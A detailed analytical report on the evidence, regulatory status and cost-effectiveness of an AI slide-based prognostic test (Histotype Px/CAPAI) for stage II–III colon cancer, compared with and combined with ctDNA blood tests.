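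Folprecht nevertheless said in NCT Dresden's *Blood test improves treatment decisions for colon cancer* (2026) that the trial had demonstrated a benefit. *Highlights of ASCO 2026* describes opinion at the congress as moving towards treating ctDNA-positive stage II patients. Treating them is reasonable, because more than half of the untreated patients had a recurrence and both comparisons favour treatment. But the size of the benefit is almost unknown.

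NCT Dresden also suggests that patients without ctDNA could skip chemotherapy. CIRCULATE did not test that, because it assigned no ctDNA-negative patients to chemotherapy. Their three-year disease-free survival was 87%, but fewer than a tenth of all participants had a T4 tumour or an emergency operation, and guidelines would not have recommended chemotherapy for most of the others anyway. The academic test tracked a median of two mutations per patient and detected only 31% of the recurrences in the first three years. Because so few patients tested positive, a negative result barely changed a patient's estimated risk of recurrence.

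The test's designers accepted low sensitivity in exchange for few false positives, which are a serious problem in low-risk patients. Suppose 850 of 1,000 patients are cured and a test wrongly gives 5% of them, about 43 people, a positive result. If the test also finds half of the 150 patients whose cancer will return, it produces 75 true positives, so more than a third of positive results are wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that false positives affected COBRA, a trial in low-risk stage II patients. In that trial, ctDNA disappeared within six months in three of seven patients under observation but in only one of nine on chemotherapy, and the investigators stopped the trial early.

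### What a slide adds when the blood test is negative

A slide could be most useful after a negative blood test, because most patients test negative and some of them will still have a recurrence. Researchers from Utrecht, Oslo and DoMore Diagnostics examined this for Histotype Px in Dutch stage III patients who had chemotherapy. They presented the work at ASCO in 2025 as *Complementary value of a digital pathology biomarker to post-surgery circulating tumor DNA*. Five of the 20 authors listed in CORDIS have reported owning shares in DoMore Diagnostics. The CORDIS entry gives no results, so doctors would need figures to support the title's claim of "complementary value" before they could use it.

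Nine of the same authors have published a closely related study in full. Franken and colleagues followed 206 Dutch stage III patients, almost all treated with CAPOX. Two trained observers, rather than AI, estimated how much of each tumour was stroma, the connective tissue around the cancer cells. They classed a tumour as stroma-high if stroma made up more than half of its most invasive area.

The blood test was positive in 26 patients, and 65% of them had a recurrence within three years. But 35 of the 54 recurrences were in patients with a negative result, and 27 of those 35 patients had stroma-high tumours. Combining stage and stroma divided the 180 ctDNA-negative patients sharply:

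| Tumour findings | Patients | Three-year recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| T1–T3 and N1, stroma-low | 72 | 2.9% (0–6.7) |
| Either T4/N2 or stroma-high | 68 | 17.2% (7.4–26.0) |
| T4/N2 and stroma-high | 40 | 40.3% (22.9–53.9) |

The researchers defined these groups using the same patients in whom they measured recurrence, so the separation will probably be smaller in other patients. They also took the blood early, at a median of 13 days after surgery, which may have produced extra false negatives. But stroma still predicted recurrence after adjustment for stage and ctDNA, with a hazard ratio of 2.7. An ordinary slide can evidently contain information that neither the stage nor the blood test supplies. This result doesn't show whether DoMore-v1-CRC picks up the same information.

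CancerNetwork's *Deep Learning TME Analysis Improves Prognostic Discrimination in Stage III Colon Cancer* (2026) reports a larger study with a different AI tool, QuantCRC. The tool measures 15 features, such as stroma, immune cells and tumour budding. Sinicrope and colleagues ran it on slides from 1,817 patients in N0147, a trial of FOLFOX-based chemotherapy. Adding ctDNA to a model based on clinical features raised its c-index for disease-free survival by 0.062, and then adding QuantCRC raised it by another 0.018. For overall survival, the gains were 0.044 and 0.022.

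The gain from adding the slide was small but highly statistically significant. One reason it was small is that the slide and the blood test provide some of the same information. Tumours from ctDNA-positive patients had more stroma and more budding, while those from ctDNA-negative patients had more immune cells. The c-index also averages over all patients, so it can understate the value of a test that matters greatly to a few of them.

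### Histotype Px and ctDNA in Japan

The most direct evidence for the combination comes from GALAXY, a Japanese study that tracks patients' ctDNA after surgery without deciding their treatment. Nakamura, Kildal and colleagues assigned 1,082 of its stage II and III patients to CAPAI's three risk groups in *Novel clinical decision support (CDS) system optimizing adjuvant chemotherapy (ACT)* (2024). The table gives recurrence-free survival for those without ctDNA.

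| CAPAI group | Patients | With ctDNA 2–10 weeks after surgery | Two-year recurrence-free survival without ctDNA | Hazard ratio without ctDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 537 | 10% | 92.9% | 1 |
| Intermediate | 302 | 15% | 88.7% | 1.88 (1.08–3.27) |
| High | 243 | 26% | 80.9% | 2.96 (1.72–5.11) |

CAPAI therefore remains informative when the blood test is negative, although the abstract doesn't show how much of this comes from the slide label rather than from T and N stage. The blood test is also informative when CAPAI risk is low. One in ten low-risk patients, about 54 people, had ctDNA, and they made up a third of all ctDNA-positive patients. A doctor who withheld chemotherapy because of low CAPAI risk alone would have missed them.

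The study also compared patients who had chemotherapy with those who did not. To compare similar patients, it used a propensity score, which estimates from recorded features how likely each patient was to receive treatment. Chemotherapy was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.52 (0.35–0.79) in intermediate-risk and high-risk patients, 0.36 (0.17–0.76) in low-risk patients with ctDNA, and 0.85 (0.36–2.00) in low-risk patients without ctDNA.

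Nakamura and colleagues accurately describe the last figure as "no clear benefit", but it is not evidence of no benefit, because its interval runs from a reduction of nearly two-thirds to a doubling. A rough comparison of 0.85 with 0.52, based on their intervals, gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the true effects could easily be the same. The 0.52 also appears to include patients with ctDNA, who may account for much of the effect, so it doesn't show that a high CAPAI risk justifies chemotherapy when the blood test is negative.

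The abstract lists no conflicts of interest for De Raedt, Skrede, Hveem or Kleppe, but all four have elsewhere declared shares in DoMore Diagnostics, so the disclosures need correcting or explaining.

### Does chemotherapy help when only the slide looks dangerous?

Loeffler and colleagues address this question more directly. They trained their slide model on 1,766 German patients from DACHS, a study of people treated for colorectal cancer. A large network, already trained on over 100 million tissue images, converts each tile of the slide into 1,024 numbers. A transformer then weighs the tiles against one another to produce one risk score for the patient. Before testing the model, the researchers set the cutoff between low and high risk at the median score in the German patients.

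They then applied the model to the 1,404 GALAXY patients, who had stage II to IV cancer, including some who had had metastases surgically removed. It classed 304 as high-risk. After two years, 57.6% of the high-risk group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 79.1% of the low-risk group. The difference was significant within stage III but not within stage II or stage IV.

Among the 1,165 patients without ctDNA, the corresponding figures were 75.3% and 87.4%, a hazard ratio of 2.1. After adjustment for age, sex, T stage, N stage and metastases, that ratio fell to 1.08 (0.68–1.72), so the slide score added almost nothing for a ctDNA-negative patient whose stage the doctor already knew. It added some information for patients with ctDNA, where the adjusted ratio was 1.51 (1.06–2.15).

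The result that attracted most interest concerns chemotherapy. The table gives the hazard ratio for recurrence or death with chemotherapy against none.

| Blood test | Low slide risk | High slide risk |
|---|---|---|
| No ctDNA | 0.92 (0.64–1.31) | 0.49 (0.27–0.87) |
| ctDNA | 0.20 (0.13–0.28) | 0.25 (0.16–0.42) |

Among ctDNA-negative patients whose slides indicated a high risk, 84% of those who had chemotherapy were alive without a recurrence after two years, compared with 69% of those who did not. Among those whose slides indicated a low risk, the figures were 88.3% with chemotherapy and 86.7% without. Taken at face value, these results mean that the slide test identifies patients who need chemotherapy despite a negative blood test.

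The paper's main text reports no test for an interaction between slide risk and chemotherapy, but the published confidence intervals allow an approximate one. The hazard ratio at high slide risk (0.49) is 0.53 times the one at low slide risk (0.92), with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 to 1.06 and a p-value of about 0.07. This suggests that the effect of chemotherapy differs with slide risk, but a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 14 such comparisons.

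A bigger problem is that doctors and patients chose whether to use chemotherapy, rather than having it assigned at random. Loeffler and colleagues acknowledge that the untreated patients were older, less fit and more likely to have stage IV disease. The hazard ratios for chemotherapy appear not to be adjusted for these differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chemotherapy does nothing, and that two-year disease-free survival is 50% for patients with removed metastases and 85% for everyone else. If 10% of treated and 40% of untreated patients had metastases removed, disease-free survival would be 81.5% with chemotherapy and 71% without it. The mix of patients alone would produce a hazard ratio of about 0.60.

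Among low-risk patients, the bias could be in the opposite direction, because many of them probably had early-stage cancer and did not receive chemotherapy. When the researchers analysed ctDNA-negative, high-risk patients separately by stage, the benefit was no longer significant. This could be because the groups were small, or because stage explained the original finding.

Another possible bias is that patients whose cancer returns within weeks count as untreated because they relapse before they can start adjuvant chemotherapy. The researchers repeated the analysis from three months after surgery, which largely removes this problem, and saw similar trends.

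CIRCULATE offers a rare check on how misleading non-randomised comparisons can be. When its investigators ignored the random assignment and compared treated with untreated ctDNA-positive patients, the hazard ratio was 0.24, similar to the ratios in Japan's GALAXY study. When they compared patients by assigned group, it was about 0.5. Part of the difference arises because five patients assigned to treatment skipped it, but the rest is a reason to discount the GALAXY figures.

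Loeffler and colleagues rightly call their results hypothesis-generating. The CAPAI analysis cannot independently confirm them, because it drew on the same Japanese cohort and probably included many of the same people.

### Slide first, blood first or both?

In a 2023 article in *Nature Reviews Clinical Oncology*, summarised by Medical Xpress (2023), David Kerr and colleagues proposed analysing the slide first. High-risk patients would start chemotherapy soon after surgery without waiting for a blood test. Low-risk patients would have regular ctDNA tests and receive treatment only if tumour DNA appeared. Oslo University Hospital gives the high cost of ctDNA tests as one reason for this order, but its account does not cover what intermediate-risk patients should do.

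Starting with the blood test is closer to what the DYNAMIC and CIRCULATE investigators studied. A doctor could then use the slide only for ctDNA-negative patients, as the results from Franken, Loeffler and their colleagues suggest. The GALAXY figures for CAPAI allow a comparison of these approaches. The table gives estimates for all 1,082 patients, assuming that a doctor recommends chemotherapy to anyone with ctDNA or, where the slide is used, an intermediate or high risk.

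| Approach | First blood tests | Advised to have chemotherapy | Advised to go without | Recurrences or deaths within two years among those advised to go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide and stage only | 0 | 545 | 537 | 34, plus any among 54 patients with ctDNA |
| Blood only | 1,082 | 162 | 920 | 98 |
| Slide first, then blood if low-risk | 537 | 599 | 483 | 34 |
| Blood first, then slide if negative | 1,082 | 599 | 483 | 34 |

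(Some of these patients did have chemotherapy, so the last column would probably be somewhat higher if everyone had followed the advice.)

The order of the tests doesn't change who is treated, but starting with the slide reduces cost and delay. Half as many patients need a blood test, and those at higher risk can begin treatment weeks earlier. The wait for a blood result can be long. In the design of a Korean trial, *Platform study of circulating tumor DNA directed adjuvant chemotherapy in colon cancer*, all patients complete three months of FOLFOX or CAPOX while they wait for their ctDNA result. Three months is already the full recommended course for many low-risk stage III patients.

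The saving disappears if low-risk patients need repeated blood tests. Testing the 537 patients eight times each over two years would take about 4,300 tests, four times as many as testing everyone once. The evidence for such monitoring is also weak. Mukherjee and colleagues describe 184 patients who had regular ctDNA tests as well as the usual scans. Early treatment after a positive blood test gave only three of them lasting freedom from cancer, while scans found 14 recurrences that the blood test had missed.

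The first blood test is easier to justify than the later ones, because a positive result about four weeks after surgery still leaves time for adjuvant chemotherapy. DoMore Diagnostics' progress report on CORDIS presents Histotype Px as a test to use alone or with a blood test, and lists avoiding "costly molecular testing" as an advantage. For a low-risk stage III patient who is thinking of declining chemotherapy, the Japanese results are a good reason to pay for at least one blood test.

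Testing blood first would become more attractive if a negative result proved enough to omit chemotherapy. *Circulating Tumor DNA-Guided Adjuvant and Post-Adjuvant Therapy in Resected Colorectal Cancer* describes two trials that are testing this. CIRCULATE-US, with up to 1,912 high-risk stage II and stage III patients, randomly assigns those without ctDNA to immediate or delayed chemotherapy. VEGA, in Japan, randomly assigns ctDNA-negative patients to CAPOX or observation. Unlike in the GALAXY comparisons, random assignment determines which ctDNA-negative patients go without immediate chemotherapy. If researchers also ran CAPAI on these patients' slides, they could see whether a high-risk result identifies the ctDNA-negative patients whom chemotherapy helps.

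## Is the test approved, recommended and worth its cost?

Histotype Px Colorectal has had a European CE mark since 2022, but no treatment guideline appears to recommend it. When Min visited the company in late 2025, hospitals were using the software for validation studies, not for routine decisions about chemotherapy.

### A mark under rules that have since changed

A CE mark lets a manufacturer sell a product throughout the European Economic Area, which includes the EU and Norway. 360Dx's *DoMore Diagnostics Obtains CE Mark for AI Algorithm* (2022) dates Histotype Px's mark to late May 2022. The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) replaced an older directive, the IVDD, on 26 May that year. Histotype Px's mark is under the IVDD, according to Proscia and PathAI (2024), two companies that offer the test through their slide-viewing software.

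Under the directive, the makers of most diagnostic tests could assess their own products and declare that they met the requirements. Under the regulation, DNV explains, most tests now need a certificate from a "notified body", an independent organisation with government authority to check products. The regulation also sorts tests by risk, from class A to class D. A test that helps doctors manage cancer would normally belong in class C, the second-highest. For that class, the notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation.

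Older class C tests can stay on the market until 31 December 2028, but only if their makers met two deadlines, according to BSI (2026), another notified body. The manufacturer had to apply for certification under the new regulation by 26 May 2026, and a notified body had to accept the application by 26 September 2026. The product's legal status therefore depends on what DoMore Diagnostics did before those dates:

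- With a certificate under the new regulation, the company can sell the test without relying on the transition period.
- With an application that met both deadlines, it can sell the test under the old mark until the end of 2028, as long as it makes no significant change to the design or purpose.
- Without either, it can no longer put the test on the EU market.

The company does not appear to have announced which of these applies, and two other sources don't settle it. Matzko and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that Histotype Px "was" a CE-marked product, which could suggest that the mark had lapsed, but much of their review is in the past tense, and their table of approved products lists the test with a CE mark. Their search also ended in February 2026, before either deadline. Sectra's marketplace still labelled the product "CE" in May 2026.

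The second case seems most likely, because the company has EU funding to meet regulatory requirements and would have had a strong reason to apply in time. A hospital that wants to buy the test should ask for the new certificate or proof that a notified body accepted the application. EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, should eventually make this easy to check, but Matzko and colleagues described it as still under development.

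Proscia says Histotype Px is for research use only outside the EU. In the United States, Matzko and colleagues found only four AI products for cancer slides that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised, three for prostate cancer and one for cervical screening. The product most similar to Histotype Px is ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates a patient's prognosis from biopsy slides and clinical data. The FDA authorised it in July 2025, so this kind of test does have a route to authorisation in the United States.

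American laboratories can also offer tests they developed themselves without FDA authorisation. The FDA tried to extend its authority over such tests, but Matzko and colleagues report that the attempt was struck down. An outside laboratory could not easily develop its own version of Histotype Px because the developers have not released the trained networks.

### What the mark does and does not show

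A manufacturer that puts a CE mark on a diagnostic test takes legal responsibility for its safety and for its performance in the stated use. The mark does not show that patients live longer or better when doctors follow the result, and it does not oblige a health service to pay for the test. According to *DoMore Diagnostics uses AI to personalise cancer treatment* (Linden, 2024), the company also has ISO 13485 certification. That standard covers how a company designs, makes and documents medical devices, not how well a particular product predicts death from cancer.

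Outsiders often cannot see the evidence behind a CE mark. The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence for products it authorises, whereas Matzko and colleagues found the European process less transparent. They cite a comparison of two CE-marked programs for detecting cancer in lymph nodes, in which company documents understated the number of false alarms by a factor of up to five. Histotype Px is better documented than many products because its developers published their main validation in a medical journal.

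The company's claims for the CE-marked product have also grown. In 2022 it called Histotype Px the first CE-marked product to use AI "to predict patient outcome" from images, as quoted in FDAnews' *DoMore Diagnostics Gets CE-IVD Mark for Its Histotype Px Colorectal Algorithm*. In its 2025 progress report on CORDIS, it called the product the first such biomarker to guide treatment decisions in stage II and III colorectal cancer. The published studies support the claim about predicting outcome much better than the claim about guiding treatment.

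### Guidelines and ESMO's requirements

Neither the American nor the European guidelines for colon cancer appear to recommend Histotype Px or CAPAI, and there is no sign that Norwegian or Dutch guidelines do. The European guideline dates from 2020, two years before the developers published CAPAI. The company quotes that guideline's statement that there is a "clinical need for better biomarkers", but the statement does not endorse any product.

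In its progress report, DoMore Diagnostics said it expected to make its first submission to a guideline body in 2025, but it does not appear to have announced the outcome. The company says the test needs further validation both for inclusion in guidelines and for reimbursement. Furuseth points out that the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines already include an AI biomarker, but that test is for prostate cancer.

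Under ESMO's requirements for AI biomarkers (EBAI), tests that inform treatment decisions need prospective validation. Arsela Prelaj, the oncologist who commented on the Dutch study, placed CAPAI in this category, called class C2, according to The ASCO Post.

DoMore Diagnostics describes its product in PathAI's announcement as one that "informs the decision of whether to provide adjuvant chemotherapy". That closely matches Prelaj's definition of C2, although the company could argue that its software only estimates prognosis and leaves the treatment decision to the doctor. None of the published studies meets the requirement. Even in QUASAR 2, where the developers fixed their analysis in advance, the patients had completed the trial years earlier.

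In the meantime, Prelaj suggested using CAPAI to choose which patients to monitor with blood tests for tumour DNA, much as Kerr and colleagues had proposed. She also listed practical obstacles to wider use, including standardisation and fitting the test into hospital routines.

### The Oslo clinical study

The developers' institute, the Institute for Cancer Genetics and Informatics (ICGI), has announced a study that could provide prospective evidence. The institute aims to show that combining AI with the pathologist's assessment makes treatment more personalised and benefits patients, according to its *ICGI will lead the world's first clinical study using AI*. Andreas Kleppe, who led the 2022 CAPAI study, is the main investigator. The institute plans to include about 2,000 patients from Norway, the United Kingdom and other countries, according to its *Latest updates from ICGI*.

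The announcement seems to date from January 2024, because it mentions a newspaper interview "just a few days into the new year" and appears in the institute's news list between an article from 2023 and a thesis defence in April 2024. Nearly three years later, the institute's announcements still give no start date, registration number or endpoints, and no indication of whether patients will be randomly assigned to AI-guided treatment. It is therefore unclear whether the study has enrolled anyone.

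If it had not begun by January 2025, it can also no longer be called the first of its kind, because the small OncoProg study of treatment decisions enrolled its first patient that month.

The study's design will determine what can be learned from 2,000 patients. Suppose 900 of them (45%) are low-risk, close to the share in the earlier studies, and 94% of low-risk patients survive their cancer for three years.

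| Possible design | What it could show about three-year survival |
|---|---|
| All 900 low-risk patients go without chemotherapy | Survival without treatment, to within about 1.6 percentage points either way, but not what chemotherapy would have added |
| The 900 are randomly assigned to chemotherapy or none | With 80% power, that going without costs less than about 4.4 points, if the true loss is zero |
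| All 2,000 are randomly assigned to AI-guided or usual treatment | The overall difference between the two strategies, to within about 3 points either way |

The second design would answer the question most directly, but chemotherapy probably adds only about one to three points in low-risk patients, so the trial could succeed even if patients lost the whole benefit. In the third design, fewer than half of the patients are low-risk, so a loss of 2 points among them would lower survival in the AI-guided group by only about 0.9 points. A study of this size would be more useful for measuring side effects, quality of life and how often doctors follow the result, because those differences are likely to be much larger.

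### Building CAPAI into hospital software

Oslo University Hospital and DoMore Diagnostics are also preparing the test for routine use. The hospital's *Accelerating implementation of AI-based methods in clinical practice* (last updated May 2026) describes a project to build CAPAI into Sectra's pathology software. The Norwegian Cancer Society funds the project through a programme for methods ready for use in healthcare, and the patient organisation NORILCO takes part.

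Integration would remove a possible source of error, because doctors now have to combine the label with the pathologist's findings themselves. Sectra's listing divides lymph node counts into more than 12 and fewer than 12, which leaves out a patient with exactly 12. A program would apply the published rule consistently to every patient, provided that the pathologist's findings reached it correctly.

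The project will also add warnings for poor image quality, and experience with another program suggests that these are worthwhile. MSIntuit, a CE-marked program that looks for signs of lost mismatch repair in bowel cancer slides, checks each slide for pen marks, blur and other faults before analysing it. Matzko and colleagues report that pathologists could not detect some of the blurred areas, and that the program was less accurate without this check.

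However, a quality warning would probably not stop labels from changing with the scanner, as they did in the 2020 validation. Both scanners can produce sharp images, so there may be no fault to detect.

Calibration is the more relevant safeguard. The developers of MSIntuit adjust its threshold at each new laboratory, using 30 slides from tumours known to have the feature it detects. To calibrate Histotype Px the same way, a laboratory would have to wait years to learn which of its new patients die of cancer, so it would need to compare the test's labels from two scanners instead.

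Thirty slides would be too few for this. If three of the 30 changed label, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Measuring a rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points would take roughly 400 slides. The laboratory would also need to repeat some of the comparison after replacing a scanner or changing its stain, because either change can shift the scores unnoticed.

The company is also developing a cloud portal to which hospitals would send their images. This could make it easier to monitor scores from many hospitals in one place, but hospitals would have to be satisfied with its security. The agreements with Sectra, Proscia and PathAI make the software easier to install, but they are not evidence that hospitals are using it in patient care.

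Bakker, who presented the Dutch results, says that prospective validation must come before routine use, but preparation for routine use can proceed during that validation. A clinical study needs reliable software in the participating hospitals, and until its findings are available, they could restrict the test results to patients who have joined the study.

### The Norwegian cost-effectiveness study

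In *Is Risk-Stratifying Patients with Colorectal Cancer Using a Deep Learning-Based Prognostic Biomarker*, Kenseth, Kantorova and colleagues (2024) estimated whether the test would be good value for the Norwegian health system. They built separate partitioned survival models for stages II and III. Such models use survival curves to estimate how many patients are in each state of health over time, typically free of recurrence, living with recurrence or dead. The researchers then assigned costs and a quality of life to each state.

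They compared using the test to decide who should have chemotherapy with giving chemotherapy to everyone, which they called standard care. Their main measure of health was the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), in which one year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health counts as less.

The test came out as both cheaper and more effective in each stage. Two figures combine the savings with the health gain:

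net monetary benefit = (QALYs gained × value of one QALY) − extra cost

net health benefit = net monetary benefit / value of one QALY

| Stage | Net monetary benefit per patient (2021 kroner) | Net health benefit per patient (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|
| II | 270,934 | 0.99 |
| III | 195,419 | 0.71 |

Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's value for a QALY, about 275,000 kroner. The 0.99 includes money saved as well as health gained, so it doesn't mean that each stage II patient gained almost a year of healthy life.

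The study compares the test with giving everyone chemotherapy. That comparison is reasonable for fit patients with stage III disease, but not for stage II, where the study reports its largest benefit but guidelines advise against routine treatment. Suppose doctors would normally treat 20 of 100 stage II patients and the test labels 50 of the 100 low-risk. The test would spare 50 patients chemotherapy compared with treating everyone, but at most 20 compared with normal practice, and it might lead to chemotherapy for some of the other 80.

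The finding that patients do better with less chemotherapy depends on how much the treatment helps those who would go without it. For health to improve overall, low-risk patients must lose less from a higher risk of cancer death than they gain by avoiding side effects. A simple calculation with invented values shows how close this can be. Suppose that chemotherapy has three costs in health:

- Side effects during treatment cost each patient 0.05 QALYs.
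- Treatment kills 0.5% of patients, who each lose 10 QALYs, an average of 0.05 per patient.
- Nerve damage affects 15% of patients and lowers their quality of life by 0.05 for ten years, an average of 0.075 per patient.

Chemotherapy's harms total 0.175 QALYs per person treated. If each person saved from cancer gains 10 QALYs, chemotherapy improves average health when it saves more than 1.75 people per 100. The estimated gain in CAPAI's low-risk group was 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the drugs and their effect. Leaving out chemotherapy would therefore improve average health by 0.055 QALYs at the lower figure and reduce it by 0.105 at the higher one. No randomised trial has measured the effect of chemotherapy in this group, so modellers have to assume whether the gain exceeds 1.75 percentage points.

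The reported net benefit of 0.99 from giving chemotherapy to fewer people also looks high. Even if every additional survivor in QUASAR (3.6 per 100 treated patients) gained 15 QALYs, the average gain would be 0.54 QALYs per patient treated. A net benefit nearly twice that size would require large savings, severe harm from chemotherapy, or survival curves that gave the tested patients an advantage unrelated to the test.

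Two of the researchers, David Kerr and Hanne Askautrud, have also worked on studies of the classifier. Oslo University Hospital plans new economic analyses as part of the Sectra project. These would be more informative if they compared the test with current Norwegian practice, including three-month courses of chemotherapy, and showed how the result depends on how much chemotherapy benefits low-risk patients.

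### Could the test spare 250,000 patients a year?

The project's entry on CORDIS gives no calculation for this estimate, which ICT&health repeated, but it is possible to rebuild it:

patients spared = operations × share who have chemotherapy × share of those who are low-risk

The company estimates that surgeons perform about a million operations a year worldwide for stage II and III disease, which is plausible because it is about half of all new colorectal cancer cases. It is less clear what share of these patients have chemotherapy. The company says "most", but according to ISRCTN's entry for the OncoProg study, about half of patients with early-stage colon cancer have it. CAPAI classed 41% of patients as low risk in QUASAR 2 and 47% in the Dutch study. A stricter measure counts only patients whom CAPAI moved to low risk from a higher guideline group, who were 30% of QUASAR 2 patients, according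 to The ASCO Post.

| Assumptions | Patients treated now | Low-risk share | Patients spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% treated, QUASAR 2 risk groups | 600,000 | 41% | 246,000 |
| Half treated, Dutch risk groups | 500,000 | 47% | 235,000 |
| 80% treated, only those whom CAPAI moved to low risk | 800,000 | 30% | 240,000 |
| 65% of stage III and 20% of stage II treated, QUASAR 2 risk groups | 425,000 | 41% | 174,000 |

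The first three rows use different but reasonable sets of numbers, and each gives roughly 250,000 patients. The last row gives about 30% fewer. It assumes equal numbers of patients in each stage and treatment rates closer to the guidelines and the Ontario figures, though the exact percentages are guesses.

All four rows assume that every hospital uses the test and that every low-risk patient then goes without chemotherapy. Many hospitals do not have slide scanners, and some patients will want treatment even for a small benefit. If a fifth of the 425,000 treated patients had access to the test and four in five of those at low risk followed the result, about 28,000 people a year would avoid chemotherapy. The low-risk share among treated patients may also be smaller than in the studies, because doctors already tend to withhold chemotherapy from patients who seem at low risk.

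The estimate leaves out people who would start chemotherapy because of the test. In the last row of the table, 575,000 patients currently go without chemotherapy. If 5% of them had it after a high-risk result, that would add almost 29,000 courses. Treating them might be a good use of the test, but it would reduce the net saving.

Calling all 250,000 courses "unnecessary" is also an overstatement. If chemotherapy raises three-year cancer-specific survival by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points in low-risk patients, withholding it from 250,000 of them would lead to 3,000 to 7,000 more cancer deaths within three years. At the lower end, avoiding deaths from the treatment itself would offset much of this increase. The other patients would avoid side effects without losing any survival over that period, but nobody could identify them in advance.

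The company also estimates that the test could save €4 billion a year, or €16,000 for each of the 250,000 patients. In Linden's article, Furuseth puts the saving at up to €70,000 per low-risk patient. If that were typical, the total would be €17.5 billion, so the €70,000 figure can only apply to unusually expensive cases.

The price of the test could cancel out the expected savings. Linden reports that similar tests for other cancers cost around €4,000. At that price, testing all one million patients would cost €4 billion, as much as the company expects to save. DoMore Diagnostics says its test will be more affordable. A health service could also limit the cost by testing only patients who are fit for chemotherapy and willing to consider going without it.
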